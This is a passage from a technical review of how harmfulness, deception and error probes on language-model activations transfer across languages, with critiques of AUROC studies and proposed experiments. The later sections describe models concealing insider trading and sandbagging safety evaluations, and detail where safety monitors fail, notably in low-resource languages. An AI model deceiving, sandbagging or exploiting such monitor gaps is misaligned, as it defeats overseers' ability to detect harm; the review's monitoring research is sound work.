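and the retained component is 4%. Within one language, the literal and localized directions share the text-type vector. Even if their harmfulness vectors were at right angles to each other, their cosine would be $25/26 \approx 0.96$. The lengths are invented, but Joad and colleagues show that the comparison prompts matter in practice. When they compared refused harmful prompts with answered harmful prompts instead of answered harmless ones, the new English direction had a cosine of only 0.47 with the old.

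Text type doesn't explain everything, and Llama probably handles Hausa and Swahili differently. The safe prompts in both languages came from the same multilingual collection, yet Llama's retained component was −1.6% for literal Hausa prompts and 27.3% for literal Swahili ones. Native speakers also judged Llama's refusals to be relatively better in Swahili.

Token position adds another uncertainty. If the final input token belongs to the user's text, it may be a question mark in one set of prompts and a fragment of a word in another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, scores along a harm direction at this position mostly reflected which token ended the instruction. If the final token is instead a formatting marker, the direction may reflect refusal more than harmfulness, since Zhao and colleagues found the two at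 different positions. Reading only layer 16 could also miss a signal that appears in an earlier or later layer, as reading layer 30 did for Bashkir.

A fairer test would pair each harmful LoDNA prompt with a matched harmless prompt in the same language and take every reading at the same formatting marker. It would also help to rebuild the English direction using safe English text of the kind used for Twi. If the old and new English directions had a cosine near 0.1, we could conclude little about Twi from its low figures. Kompella and Mahajan's cosine of 0.90 shows that matched prompts can reveal strong agreement, but they used different languages and a different model, so we can't use it to predict the result for LoDNA.

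### What a cosine can justify

A high cosine between well-matched directions supports the claim that harmful requests move activations in much the same direction in both languages. An English probe built along that direction should have a positive slope in the other language, though its size may differ. In Sarvam-30B, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. With a cosine of 0.90, the Indian-language differences extend only about 53% to 60% as far along the English direction as the English difference does. The cosine also doesn't measure the intercept, because subtracting each language's harmless average removes it. So even a cosine of 1 doesn't justify using the English threshold in the other language or show that individual features within the direction keep their meaning.

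A low cosine means the English direction captures little of the difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in the other language. The model could still have a usable harmfulness signal in that language, along another direction or in another layer.

The English probe may still rank Swahili requests well. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages are 8 noise SDs apart in English, with the threshold halfway between them. With the 27% component that Llama retains for Swahili, and the same noise and intercept, the averages would be 2.2 SDs apart. The AUROC would still be 0.94, but the English threshold would catch only about 3% of harmful Swahili requests.

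A cosine has no natural pass mark either, because it depends on the scale of each number in the activation. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but tripling the first number in every activation turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. A linear probe would still give the same scores if its first weight were divided by three. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves a related result for some simple models, whose training leaves such scales undetermined and can make cosines arbitrary.

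Anyone who reports the cosine between refusal directions in two languages should also report the split-half cosine in each language, the retained component, the layer and token, and the source of the harmless prompts. Testing whether an English probe still separates harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, however, requires scoring labelled Swahili requests with that probe.

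## Testing whether harmfulness probes still separate harmful from harmless requests

Two teams have scored labelled requests in low-resource languages this way and reached different conclusions. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in languages such as Swahili and Amharic still score above harmless ones, and concluded that models recognise the harm but fail to act on it. Balani and Panda found that the separation shrinks considerably in the same languages when the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and concluded that the models represent harm less well. Resolving the disagreement requires a close comparison of the prompts each team used.

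### Evidence that the signal survives

PolyRefuse is the prompt collection behind the finding of parallel refusal directions in 14 languages. Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate to extend it to 23 languages. Their test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. They ran these prompts through Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which responses were refusals.

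On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma still refused 70.3% in the low-resource group, but Qwen refused only 28.8%. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near 10% on average in that group, but some individual results were unusual. In Amharic, for example, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When people checked 600 of the judge's labels, they agreed with 92.5%. Most errors were answers that the judge had counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

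The team then averaged activations over the ten high-resource languages to build one harmfulness direction, and used it to score prompts in the other 13. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including several where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so a threshold set on high-resource languages would miss many of them. Choosing a new threshold with one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts often made the classifier much better. With so few examples, this usually worked better than building a new direction in the target language.

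The drop in scores was clearest for harmful prompts, which suggests that the slope shrank in addition to the change in intercept. An equal drop for harmful and harmless prompts would have matched the Language A case from earlier, where only the intercept changes and a new threshold fully corrects the problem.

Aziz and colleagues also showed that the direction affects whether models refuse. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though it had to be added at a higher strength there. The team then built a classifier from ten such directions, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, and added the harmfulness direction only to prompts that the classifier flagged. Refusals of harmful prompts in low-resource languages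 rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

The remaining failures are perhaps the best evidence that detecting harm and refusing are separate. In Qwen, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts, but the model still answered many of them, even with the direction added. These flagged but answered prompts made up 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts. In Gemma, however, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had missed.

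The results also held when native speakers, rather than Google Translate, prepared the harmful prompts. Native speakers translated the prompts in MultiJail and wrote or edited those in IndoSafety, which are in Indonesian and related languages such as Javanese. The best Gemma classifiers had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 93% on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety.

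### Why the harmless prompts matter

Aziz and colleagues took all their harmless prompts from PolyRefuse, which drew them from Alpaca, even when the harmful prompts came from MultiJail or IndoSafety. A probe could separate a request for a bomb recipe from a request for a poem just by detecting crime as a topic, or alarming words. Researchers call harmless prompts like the poem request easy negatives. Hard negatives are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the request to get back into one's own email account.

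The experiments that added the harmfulness direction don't solve this problem. Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so a restored refusal doesn't show that the model recognised harm. The selectivity came from the classifier, and the harmless requests the team tested it on were all easy to tell from harmful ones.

Averaged over the different numbers of calibration examples, the classifier's F1 score in low-resource languages was 0.90 for Gemma, 0.82 for Qwen and 0.72 for Llama. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts flagged with the share of flags that are correct. Llama's score is only slightly above the 0.70 that a classifier would get by flagging all 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

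Even in English, a probe can perform poorly on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built directions from AdvBench and Alpaca in five models and tested them on 70 harmful requests, each paired with a legitimate request on the same topic. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the original kind of test to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At its original threshold, the Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

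The AUROCs in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* support a narrower claim than the title. They show that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures. Aziz and colleagues also conclude that the refusal gaps come more from models failing to act on a representation of harmfulness than from lacking one. But the signal could easily still be weaker than in English, because the tests used harmless requests that are easy to tell apart from harmful ones.

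### The test with hard negatives

Balani and Panda trained logistic probes on English activations and tested them on translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words and harmful questions written to contrast with them. Each condition had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B:

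| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
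| Hindi | Mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

For Qwen, the average drop from the easy condition to the hard one was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic in the hard condition runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the English probe may have done no better than chance.

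The three low-resource languages had the three largest drops in both models. If resource tier made no difference, the chance of this happening in one model would be 1 in 84. The Aya result adds less evidence than a second independent test would, because it used the same languages and translations. Still, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The cause is harder to establish, because low-resource languages also tend to have worse translations and less suitable tokenizers.

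Results from the easy condition give another reason to distrust easy negatives. In Aya, the probe did best in English at layer 3 of 32, where it still had an AUROC of 0.912 in Amharic. Layer 3 is probably too early for Aya to represent the purpose of an Amharic request, so the probe may be using something simpler. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one.

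### What the XSTest prompts contain

Balani and Panda mistakenly describe the 200 XSTest prompts they labelled harmful as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) explain in *XSTest* that the collection has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe prompts, which are minimal edits of the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

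The mistake is probably only in the description, because the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts match XSTest's real labels. Even if Balani and Panda had swapped the labels throughout, the AUROCs would be the same, because the probe would have learned the opposite direction. But anyone who repeated the experiment from the description could treat safe prompts as harmful.

XSTest is also easier than the word "hard" implies. The English probe reached 0.997 on it, far above the results Schwarz reports for matched pairs. These results aren't directly comparable because Balani and Panda trained on XSTest prompts, while Schwarz trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. But Schwarz also found that thresholds blocking most legitimate requests in the matched pairs flagged few of XSTest's safe prompts. A probe that does well on XSTest in French could therefore still fail on more closely matched pairs.

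### Could bad translations explain the collapse?

XSTest is unusually difficult to translate. Its safe prompts include words with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and figures of speech such as "killing time". French and Spanish also use "kill" in this phrase (*tuer le temps*, *matar el tiempo*), but a Swahili speaker would more naturally say "pass time" (*kupitisha muda*). A natural Swahili translation therefore removes the alarming word, which makes the prompt easier to recognize as harmless. A literal translation keeps the word but may be nonsense, and the model might reasonably interpret it as a request about killing.

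Balani and Panda translated every prompt with one small model, NLLB-200-distilled-600M, and don't report a check by native speakers. We can estimate how bad the translations would have to be to explain the results. Suppose a correctly translated test would give an AUROC of 0.99, but a share $d$ of both the harmful and the harmless prompts has lost its meaning, and every comparison involving one of those prompts is a coin toss. Then

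$$\text{AUROC} = 0.99\,(1-d)^2 + 0.5\,\bigl[1-(1-d)^2\bigr].$$

To explain Qwen's results, $d$ would have to be about 24% in Swahili and about 65% in Amharic. It seems quite possible that the Swahili translation lost a quarter of these prompts. The Amharic translation would have to be remarkably bad to lose two-thirds of them, so something else probably contributes to that result as well.

To check the translations, Balani and Panda translated them back into English with the same model and used chrF to compare the results with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all had chrF scores of about 68, but their drops in Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Swahili and Mandarin also had similar chrF scores, 61.9 and 62.4, but their drops were 0.204 and 0.035. General translation quality, at least as chrF measures it, doesn't explain these gaps.

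But this check has the weaknesses of both chrF and back-translation described earlier. If the model translates "killing time" literally in both directions, the back-translation will match the original English even if the translation lost the idiom's meaning.

After controlling for chrF, the correlation between resource tier and the drop in AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen and 0.709 for Aya. The reported p-values, 0.038 and 0.032, are slightly too low. Nine languages and one control variable leave six degrees of freedom, which gives p-values of about 0.056 and 0.049. The choice of languages matters more than whether the p-values fall below 0.05. Removing Amharic, which had both the worst chrF and the largest drop, weakens the correlation between chrF and the AUROC drop in Qwen from −0.75 to −0.46.

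### Could the tokenizer explain it?

Balani and Panda found larger drops in languages with high tokenizer fertility, which they measured as tokens per English word. The correlation was 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. When they controlled for both fertility and chrF, the correlation between tier and the drop fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was statistically significant. Fertility wasn't significant either when they controlled for tier and chrF. Nine languages are too few to separate such closely related causes.

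Individual languages are more informative, and they give little support to the fertility explanation. In Qwen, Hindi needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic, but AUROC dropped by only 0.069 for Hindi, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Aya needs more tokens than Qwen for both Amharic and Telugu, yet its drops were smaller (0.365 against 0.416 for Amharic, and 0.173 against 0.208 for Telugu). The models differ in many other ways, so this second comparison doesn't rule out an effect of fertility. A cleaner test would be to add Telugu, Amharic and Swahili words to one model's vocabulary and measure the drop again, as Balani and Panda suggest.

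### Could the choice of layer explain it?

Balani and Panda evaluated each condition at the layer with the highest English AUROC. For Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard negatives. When English AUROCs are as high as 0.997, several layers may be almost tied, and a tiny difference in English could determine the layer used for the other languages. That layer may not be one where Amharic and English activations are similar.

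Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, chose their layer by looking for that similarity. Their probe, OMNIGuard, averages activations over all the tokens in a prompt. For each layer, they computed a universality score,

$$U = \overline{\cos}(\text{sentence, its translation}) - \overline{\cos}(\text{sentence, translation of a different sentence}),$$

where the bars denote averages over many pairs. If translations have an average cosine of 0.8 with the English original and unrelated sentences have 0.5, then $U$ is 0.3. Subtracting the second average matters because activations at some layers are similar whatever the text means. The calculation needs no harmfulness labels, so a tester can choose a layer without using up any test prompts.

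In Llama-3.3-70B, the score for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of about 80. On four toxicity datasets, OMNIGuard averaged 73.4% accuracy at this layer, 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. A poor choice of layer can therefore lower accuracy a lot, though perhaps not enough to explain Amharic's fall to 0.561. Balani and Panda extracted activations from every layer, so they could show how much layer choice contributed by reporting the hard AUROC for each layer in each language.

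The new condition used different harmless prompts, but it also took its harmful prompts from a different source and used a newly trained probe. So we can't attribute the whole drop to the harmless prompts being harder.

Balani and Panda also broke the rule about keeping all versions of a prompt in the same split by fitting each probe on all 450 English prompts and then scoring translations of those same prompts. With 3,584 weights, Qwen's probe could partly memorise individual prompts, and it would then correctly classify a French translation whose activation is close to the English original's. Memorisation would help less in languages where translations are further from their originals. Some of the gap between French and Swahili could therefore come from how closely the model aligns translations in general, even if it represented harm equally well in both.

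### A failed transfer is not a missing signal

Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only that an English probe fails in Amharic. Qwen could still represent harm well in Amharic, along a different direction. Similarly, in Schwarz's English tests, probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca struggled to separate matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but probes trained on labelled pairs could separate them in all three models tested. A probe trained on Amharic hard negatives might also succeed, but neither team has tried one.

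The distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to deploy an English probe unchanged, since the probe fails either way, but it matters for repairing the probe. A new threshold cannot help much when the AUROC is 0.561. If a new direction works, the operator needs labelled Amharic prompts rather than a better language model.

### Why the Swahili and Amharic results disagree

The AUROCs from Aziz and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the finding by Oppong and colleagues that Swahili and Amharic retain little or none of the English refusal signal. The discrepancy arises partly because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, while the retained component measures the size of the signal. A probe can still rank prompts well from a small signal if the noise is small too. In the earlier calculation, for example, Llama's 27% component for Swahili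 gave an AUROC of 0.94.

That can't explain the negative components, such as −7.4% for Amharic in Llama. A negative component means the average harmful prompt scores below the average safe one, which would normally put the AUROC below 0.5.

Oppong and colleagues also derived their direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which averages out whatever is peculiar to each. This difference can't be the main explanation, because Balani and Panda also trained on English alone, and with easy negatives their Qwen probe reached 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. It could still contribute. If every language's direction were the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that language, with all the parts equally long and at right angles to one another, a new language's direction would have a cosine of 0.50 with the English direction and 0.67 with the pooled one.

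Layer choice is an unlikely explanation for Qwen too, since one team read layer 15 and the other layer 16. The prompts are therefore the most likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless texts into each language, so a probe can use any difference in style or topic between AdvBench and Alpaca in every language. In the prompts that Oppong and colleagues used, the difference in text type may have varied by language, which could hide a shared harmfulness signal. The same confound could make Aziz and colleagues overestimate how much of the signal is shared across languages and Oppong and colleagues underestimate it.

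### Does training on more languages help?

Training a probe on several languages does not necessarily fix poor transfer from English. Li and colleagues tested this on code-switched prompts, which mix English with another language. They compared an English-trained harmfulness probe with one trained on ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Tamil, using 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples per language. Across four models, the average AUROC was 0.503 for the English-trained probe and 0.497 for the multilingual one, where 0.5 is chance.

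The test probably had a problem unrelated to transfer between languages, so its result is weak evidence that more languages don't help. The English-trained probes averaged only 0.51 even on the English prompts, which a failure to transfer can't explain. Harmfulness probes in another part of the same audit averaged 0.98. The labels came from Llama Guard 3 and may not have matched what the probe measures.

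The detailed results are also unstable. Accuracy improved in 19 of the 40 combinations of model and language and got worse in 21. Mistral's change was +0.033 in one run and −0.034 in a second. Each combination had only 100 prompts, so if half were positive, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.06. Li and colleagues note that code-switched prompts don't test full translation. The experiment shows that this retraining didn't fix this probe on this test, but it provides little evidence about Swahili prompts in general.

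OMNIGuard's results are more encouraging. Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 English training examples into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers such as Base64, then trained a small neural network on half of these languages. On seven translated benchmarks, the network averaged 84.9% accuracy across all the languages and 81.9% on those left out of training. PolyGuard, a separate safety model that they fine-tuned on the same half, reached 75.1% on the left-out languages.

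But several of those benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On the two that include harmless text, OMNIGuard's accuracy in unseen languages was 72.8% and 71.4%. Verma and colleagues also found that its accuracy could be fairly high in languages where the underlying model did little better than chance at telling whether a film review was positive. Either harm is easier to detect than sentiment in those languages, or the harmful-only benchmarks overstate OMNIGuard's accuracy. Finding out which would require testing it on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

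### An experiment that would decide the dispute

The deciding experiment would compare an English-trained probe with one trained in the target language, using the same carefully translated hard negatives. Native speakers would produce harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones in each language, then relabel them. Swahili, Amharic and Telugu would cover the disputed languages, French would provide a comparison, and Hindi would help separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of resource tier.

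Each harmful request should be scored against both its harmless twin and an ordinary Alpaca prompt, so that the two comparisons differ only in their harmless prompts. The tester would keep all versions of a request in the same split and choose layers using separate prompts or the universality score. With 200 harmful requests and 200 twins held out in each language, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC near 0.85 would be roughly ±0.04, narrow enough to distinguish 0.79 from 0.95.

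| English probe on twins | Target-language probe on twins | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal survives, and the earlier collapse came from translation, layer choice or the XSTest prompts |
| Fails | Works | The model represents harm along a different direction in that language |
| Fails | Fails | The model has little linear information about harm at the layers tested |

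The first result would support Aziz and colleagues, and the third would support Balani and Panda. The second would partly support both, because the model would contain the information but a new threshold wouldn't be enough for the English probe to detect it.

The tester should also ask the model to summarise each request in English and have a native speaker check the summary. If both probes fail only on requests that the model misunderstood, the failures come from its poor understanding of the language rather than specifically from how it represents harm.

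An easier first step would be to have native speakers correct the 450 Swahili translations from XSTest and score the corrected versions with the existing Qwen probe. If the AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.95, translation errors would account for most of the Swahili drop.

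## Testing deception, error and high-stakes probes in other languages

A harmfulness probe scores a request, and two Swahili speakers can read it and agree on a label. Deception and error probes score the model's answer. To label an answer as a lie, a tester also has to know what the model believed, and a model may recall a fact in English but not in Swahili. Deception probes are unstable even in English, so a low score in another language is hard to interpret.

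### How researchers train deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two kinds of data, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

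*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a probe with contrasting instructions. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then inserts the same factual statement as its response in both cases. The probe learns to identify, from the response's activations, which instruction the model was given. The researcher drops the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

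Since the responses are identical, the probe learns only from the difference between the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. The default pair of instructions scored only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a dataset that puts models under pressure to lie. A pair about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697, but that figure is somewhat inflated because they tried 23 such pairs and reported the best one for each test set.

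Smaller models have given even less stable results. One replication ran the released responses from Llama-3.3-70B through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes tested on the dataset they were trained on had average AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive. The role-playing data was free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data was multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about format. The small models were also processing another model's deceptive responses rather than generating their own, so these results don't show that the original 70B probe fails.

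*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* supports the format explanation, finding that probes on Llama-3.1-8B put heavy weight on surface features specific to their training data. On insider trading, restricting a probe to components that looked more abstract closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the target data, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. Conversation length can matter too. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer ones.

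If an English deception probe scores 0.5 on Swahili role-play, a tester needs to know how it scores on a new kind of English role-play before attributing the result to the language.

### A perfect score in four languages

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, makes the strongest claim that a deception probe works across languages. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, using plain questions as the honest prompts and a role-play for the lying prompts. A probe trained only on the English cases had an AUROC of 1.000 in all four other languages.

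The probe didn't read the activations directly. Nyoma compared each activation $h$ with the activations $a_1, \dots, a_{48}$ for 48 neutral English prompts, and trained the probe on the resulting list of cosines:

$$r(h) = \bigl(\cos(h, a_1), \dots, \cos(h, a_{48})\bigr).$$

This lets researchers compare models whose activations have different lengths. It also means the result applies to a probe on these 48 numbers, not to an ordinary linear probe on the activation.

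The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until both averaged 72.9 tokens. The AUROC stayed at 1.000. This rules out a probe that only measures length, but the lying prompts still set up a fiction game and the honest ones still don't. To see why this matters, suppose the probe's score is

$$s = c + fF + dD,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the prompt sets up a fiction and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is 1 if the answer is a lie. In the language test, $F$ and $D$ are always equal. Lies average $c + f + d$ and honest answers average $c$, so the data reveal only the sum $f + d$. A probe with $d = 0$, which detects fiction and knows nothing about lying, would get the same perfect score. The model only has to represent "this is a game" similarly in English and Russian, which is much easier to believe than a universal representation of deceit.

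Several of Nyoma's other results fit this explanation. In English, a probe trained on geography and tested on science scored at least 0.965 at every layer, including early ones where the model has probably not yet computed an answer. Adding the supposed deception direction to honest activations produced incoherent text in the style of fiction, such as "Harmony" for Mercury, and no plausible lies in eight attempts. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template in the English tests across subjects, but presents the language result as the paper's cleanest claim about transfer.

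Filler can also hurt a probe's performance. In a related test, padding the honest prompts cut the AUROC from 0.96 to nearly 0 for a probe transferred from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3.

There is some evidence against a pure template effect. Nyoma also made the models lie in a bluffing game, where the aim is to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. These scores are good but well below 1.000, and Nyoma didn't repeat the test across languages.

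### Separating lies from role-play

A better test would vary the format, the honesty of the answer and the language separately. Each format needs an honest version that is as close as possible to the lying one:

| Format | Honest version | Lying version |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Play a tour guide who knows the capitals | Play a tour guide who misleads tourists |
| Bluffing game | Help your teammate name the capital | Make your opponent believe in the wrong capital |
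| Pressure | A customer asks, and the truth helps your employer | A customer asks, and the truth hurts your employer |

With honest role-play in the data, $F$ can be 1 while $D$ is 0, so the tester can estimate $d$ separately. Harmless fiction with false answers would be worth adding too. If a user asks for a story in which Paris is the capital of Spain, the model's answer is false but deceives nobody. Arguably, the role-play lies in *Rift* don't deceive anybody either.

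The tester trains the probe on both versions of one English format, then scores it on that format and a new one, each in English and Swahili. Suppose the AUROC is 0.99 for the familiar format in both languages, 0.87 for the new format in English and 0.75 for the new format in Swahili. Changing the format lowers the AUROC by 0.12 in English, and changing the language as well lowers it by another 0.12. Testing only the familiar format would wrongly suggest that language doesn't matter.

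Tests of the model's own lies also need a check that the model knows the facts involved. The tester should first ask for each fact plainly in every language and keep only those the model gets right in all of them. This could eliminate most of the facts when one of the languages is low-resource, so the initial list should be long. With 24 facts per condition, an AUROC near 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.11. Narrowing that to ±0.05 takes about 100 facts per condition.

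A word-counting baseline can check for leftover cues. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains one on the same source data as the probe and tests it, unchanged, on the target data. In one test of truth probes on negated statements about Spanish–English translations, the baseline scored 0.50 while published probes had reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99, so wording couldn't explain their success. A baseline trained only on English words will find almost none of them in a Russian prompt, so it would score 0.5 even if the cues were there. The tester should therefore translate the Russian prompts back into English before running it. With this change, the baseline would probably score close to 1 on the prompts in *Rift*.

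### Probes for errors

Researchers have more evidence from other languages on probes that detect factual errors, often called hallucinations. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Their detector is a small neural network that reads the model's final layer at the first token of its answer.

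On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 64% lower in Bengali than in English and 66% lower in Urdu. But a detector trained and tested in the same language lost only 6% of its AUROC in Bengali and 11% in Urdu. The gap between the two losses was smaller on multiple-choice exam questions, where detectors lost about 20% of their AUROC in Bengali and the models' accuracy fell by about a third.

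Training on English alone gave much worse results. These are average AUROCs on the capitals questions for a version of the detector that reads attention scores, with the English-trained figures calculated from the percentage drops that Datta and colleagues report:

| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English | Trained in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
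| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

In Urdu, the English-trained detector barely beat guessing. Bad translations or labels can't explain this, because they would also have hurt the detector trained in Urdu. The final layers contain usable information about errors in every language, but a detector trained in English can't locate it. For error detection, this matches the second outcome of the experiment proposed for harmfulness, in which the English probe fails and the target-language probe works. The result may depend on the model, since *CrossHallu* (2026) found transfer between English and Arabic feasible in some of the six models it tested, including Phi4-mini and Ministral.

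Probes for whether a claim is true show a similar pattern. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate linear probe in each of eight languages. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. In Arabic, Llama-3B's own true-or-false verdicts scored 0.523, but a probe on its activations reached 0.871.

Ahmad and colleagues also found a way to recover much of this information. They took 750 claims in both languages and calculated the rotation $R$ that best lines up the Arabic activations with the English ones, after subtracting each language's average. They then replaced each Arabic activation at a few chosen layers with

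$$h' = (h - \mu_{\text{ar}})R + \mu_{\text{en}}.$$

The shift between averages corrects a change in the intercept, and the rotation corrects a change in direction. With these corrections, the score for Llama-3B's Arabic verdicts rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The rotation doesn't require truth labels, but choosing the layers does. When the researchers matched claims with the wrong translations, the average score across models and languages fell well below the uncorrected score, so the improvement depends on matching claims with their own translations. The same method might let an English probe work on Arabic activations, but the experiment corrected the model's verdicts and didn't test this.

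After a tokenizer silently deleted all non-Latin text, so that every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt reached the model empty, the researchers added a check worth copying. They converted every prompt to tokens and back for every model, and required an exact match before collecting any activations.

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, tested a more elaborate detector that combines information from many layers. On Mistral-7B and the HaluEval dataset, its AUROC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla (Bengali) and 0.785 in Amharic. The decline matches the languages' resource tiers, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the detector was trained only on English, so these figures may not measure transfer.

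The answers in these tests also came from datasets rather than from Mistral. In the paper's second dataset, the correct answers are reference answers and the wrong ones come from a small Gemma model, so a detector could do well by recognising Gemma's style. Alvi and colleagues checked the Amharic translations only by back-translation, so bad translations could also have caused the drop.

### Why wrong answers and lies need separate tests

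An error detector can't establish whether a model is being deceptive, because deception depends on whether the model believes what it says. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is making an honest mistake. If it believes this but answers "Canberra" to mislead someone, it is lying even though the answer is correct.

Pooling the two creates a particular problem between languages, because models make more honest mistakes in languages they know less well. Suppose a probe ranks every lie above every honest answer and can't tell honest mistakes from correct answers. A tester labels all false answers as deceptive and compares them with true, honest ones. If 90% of the false answers in English are lies, the AUROC is

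$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

If only 30% of the false answers in Swahili are lies, the same calculation gives 0.65, so the probe appears to fail in Swahili even though it detects lies perfectly in both languages.

Experiments in English show that a probe trained to detect deception can fail to detect error. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each one, so a shared direction may exist, but training on one kind of falsehood does not necessarily find it.

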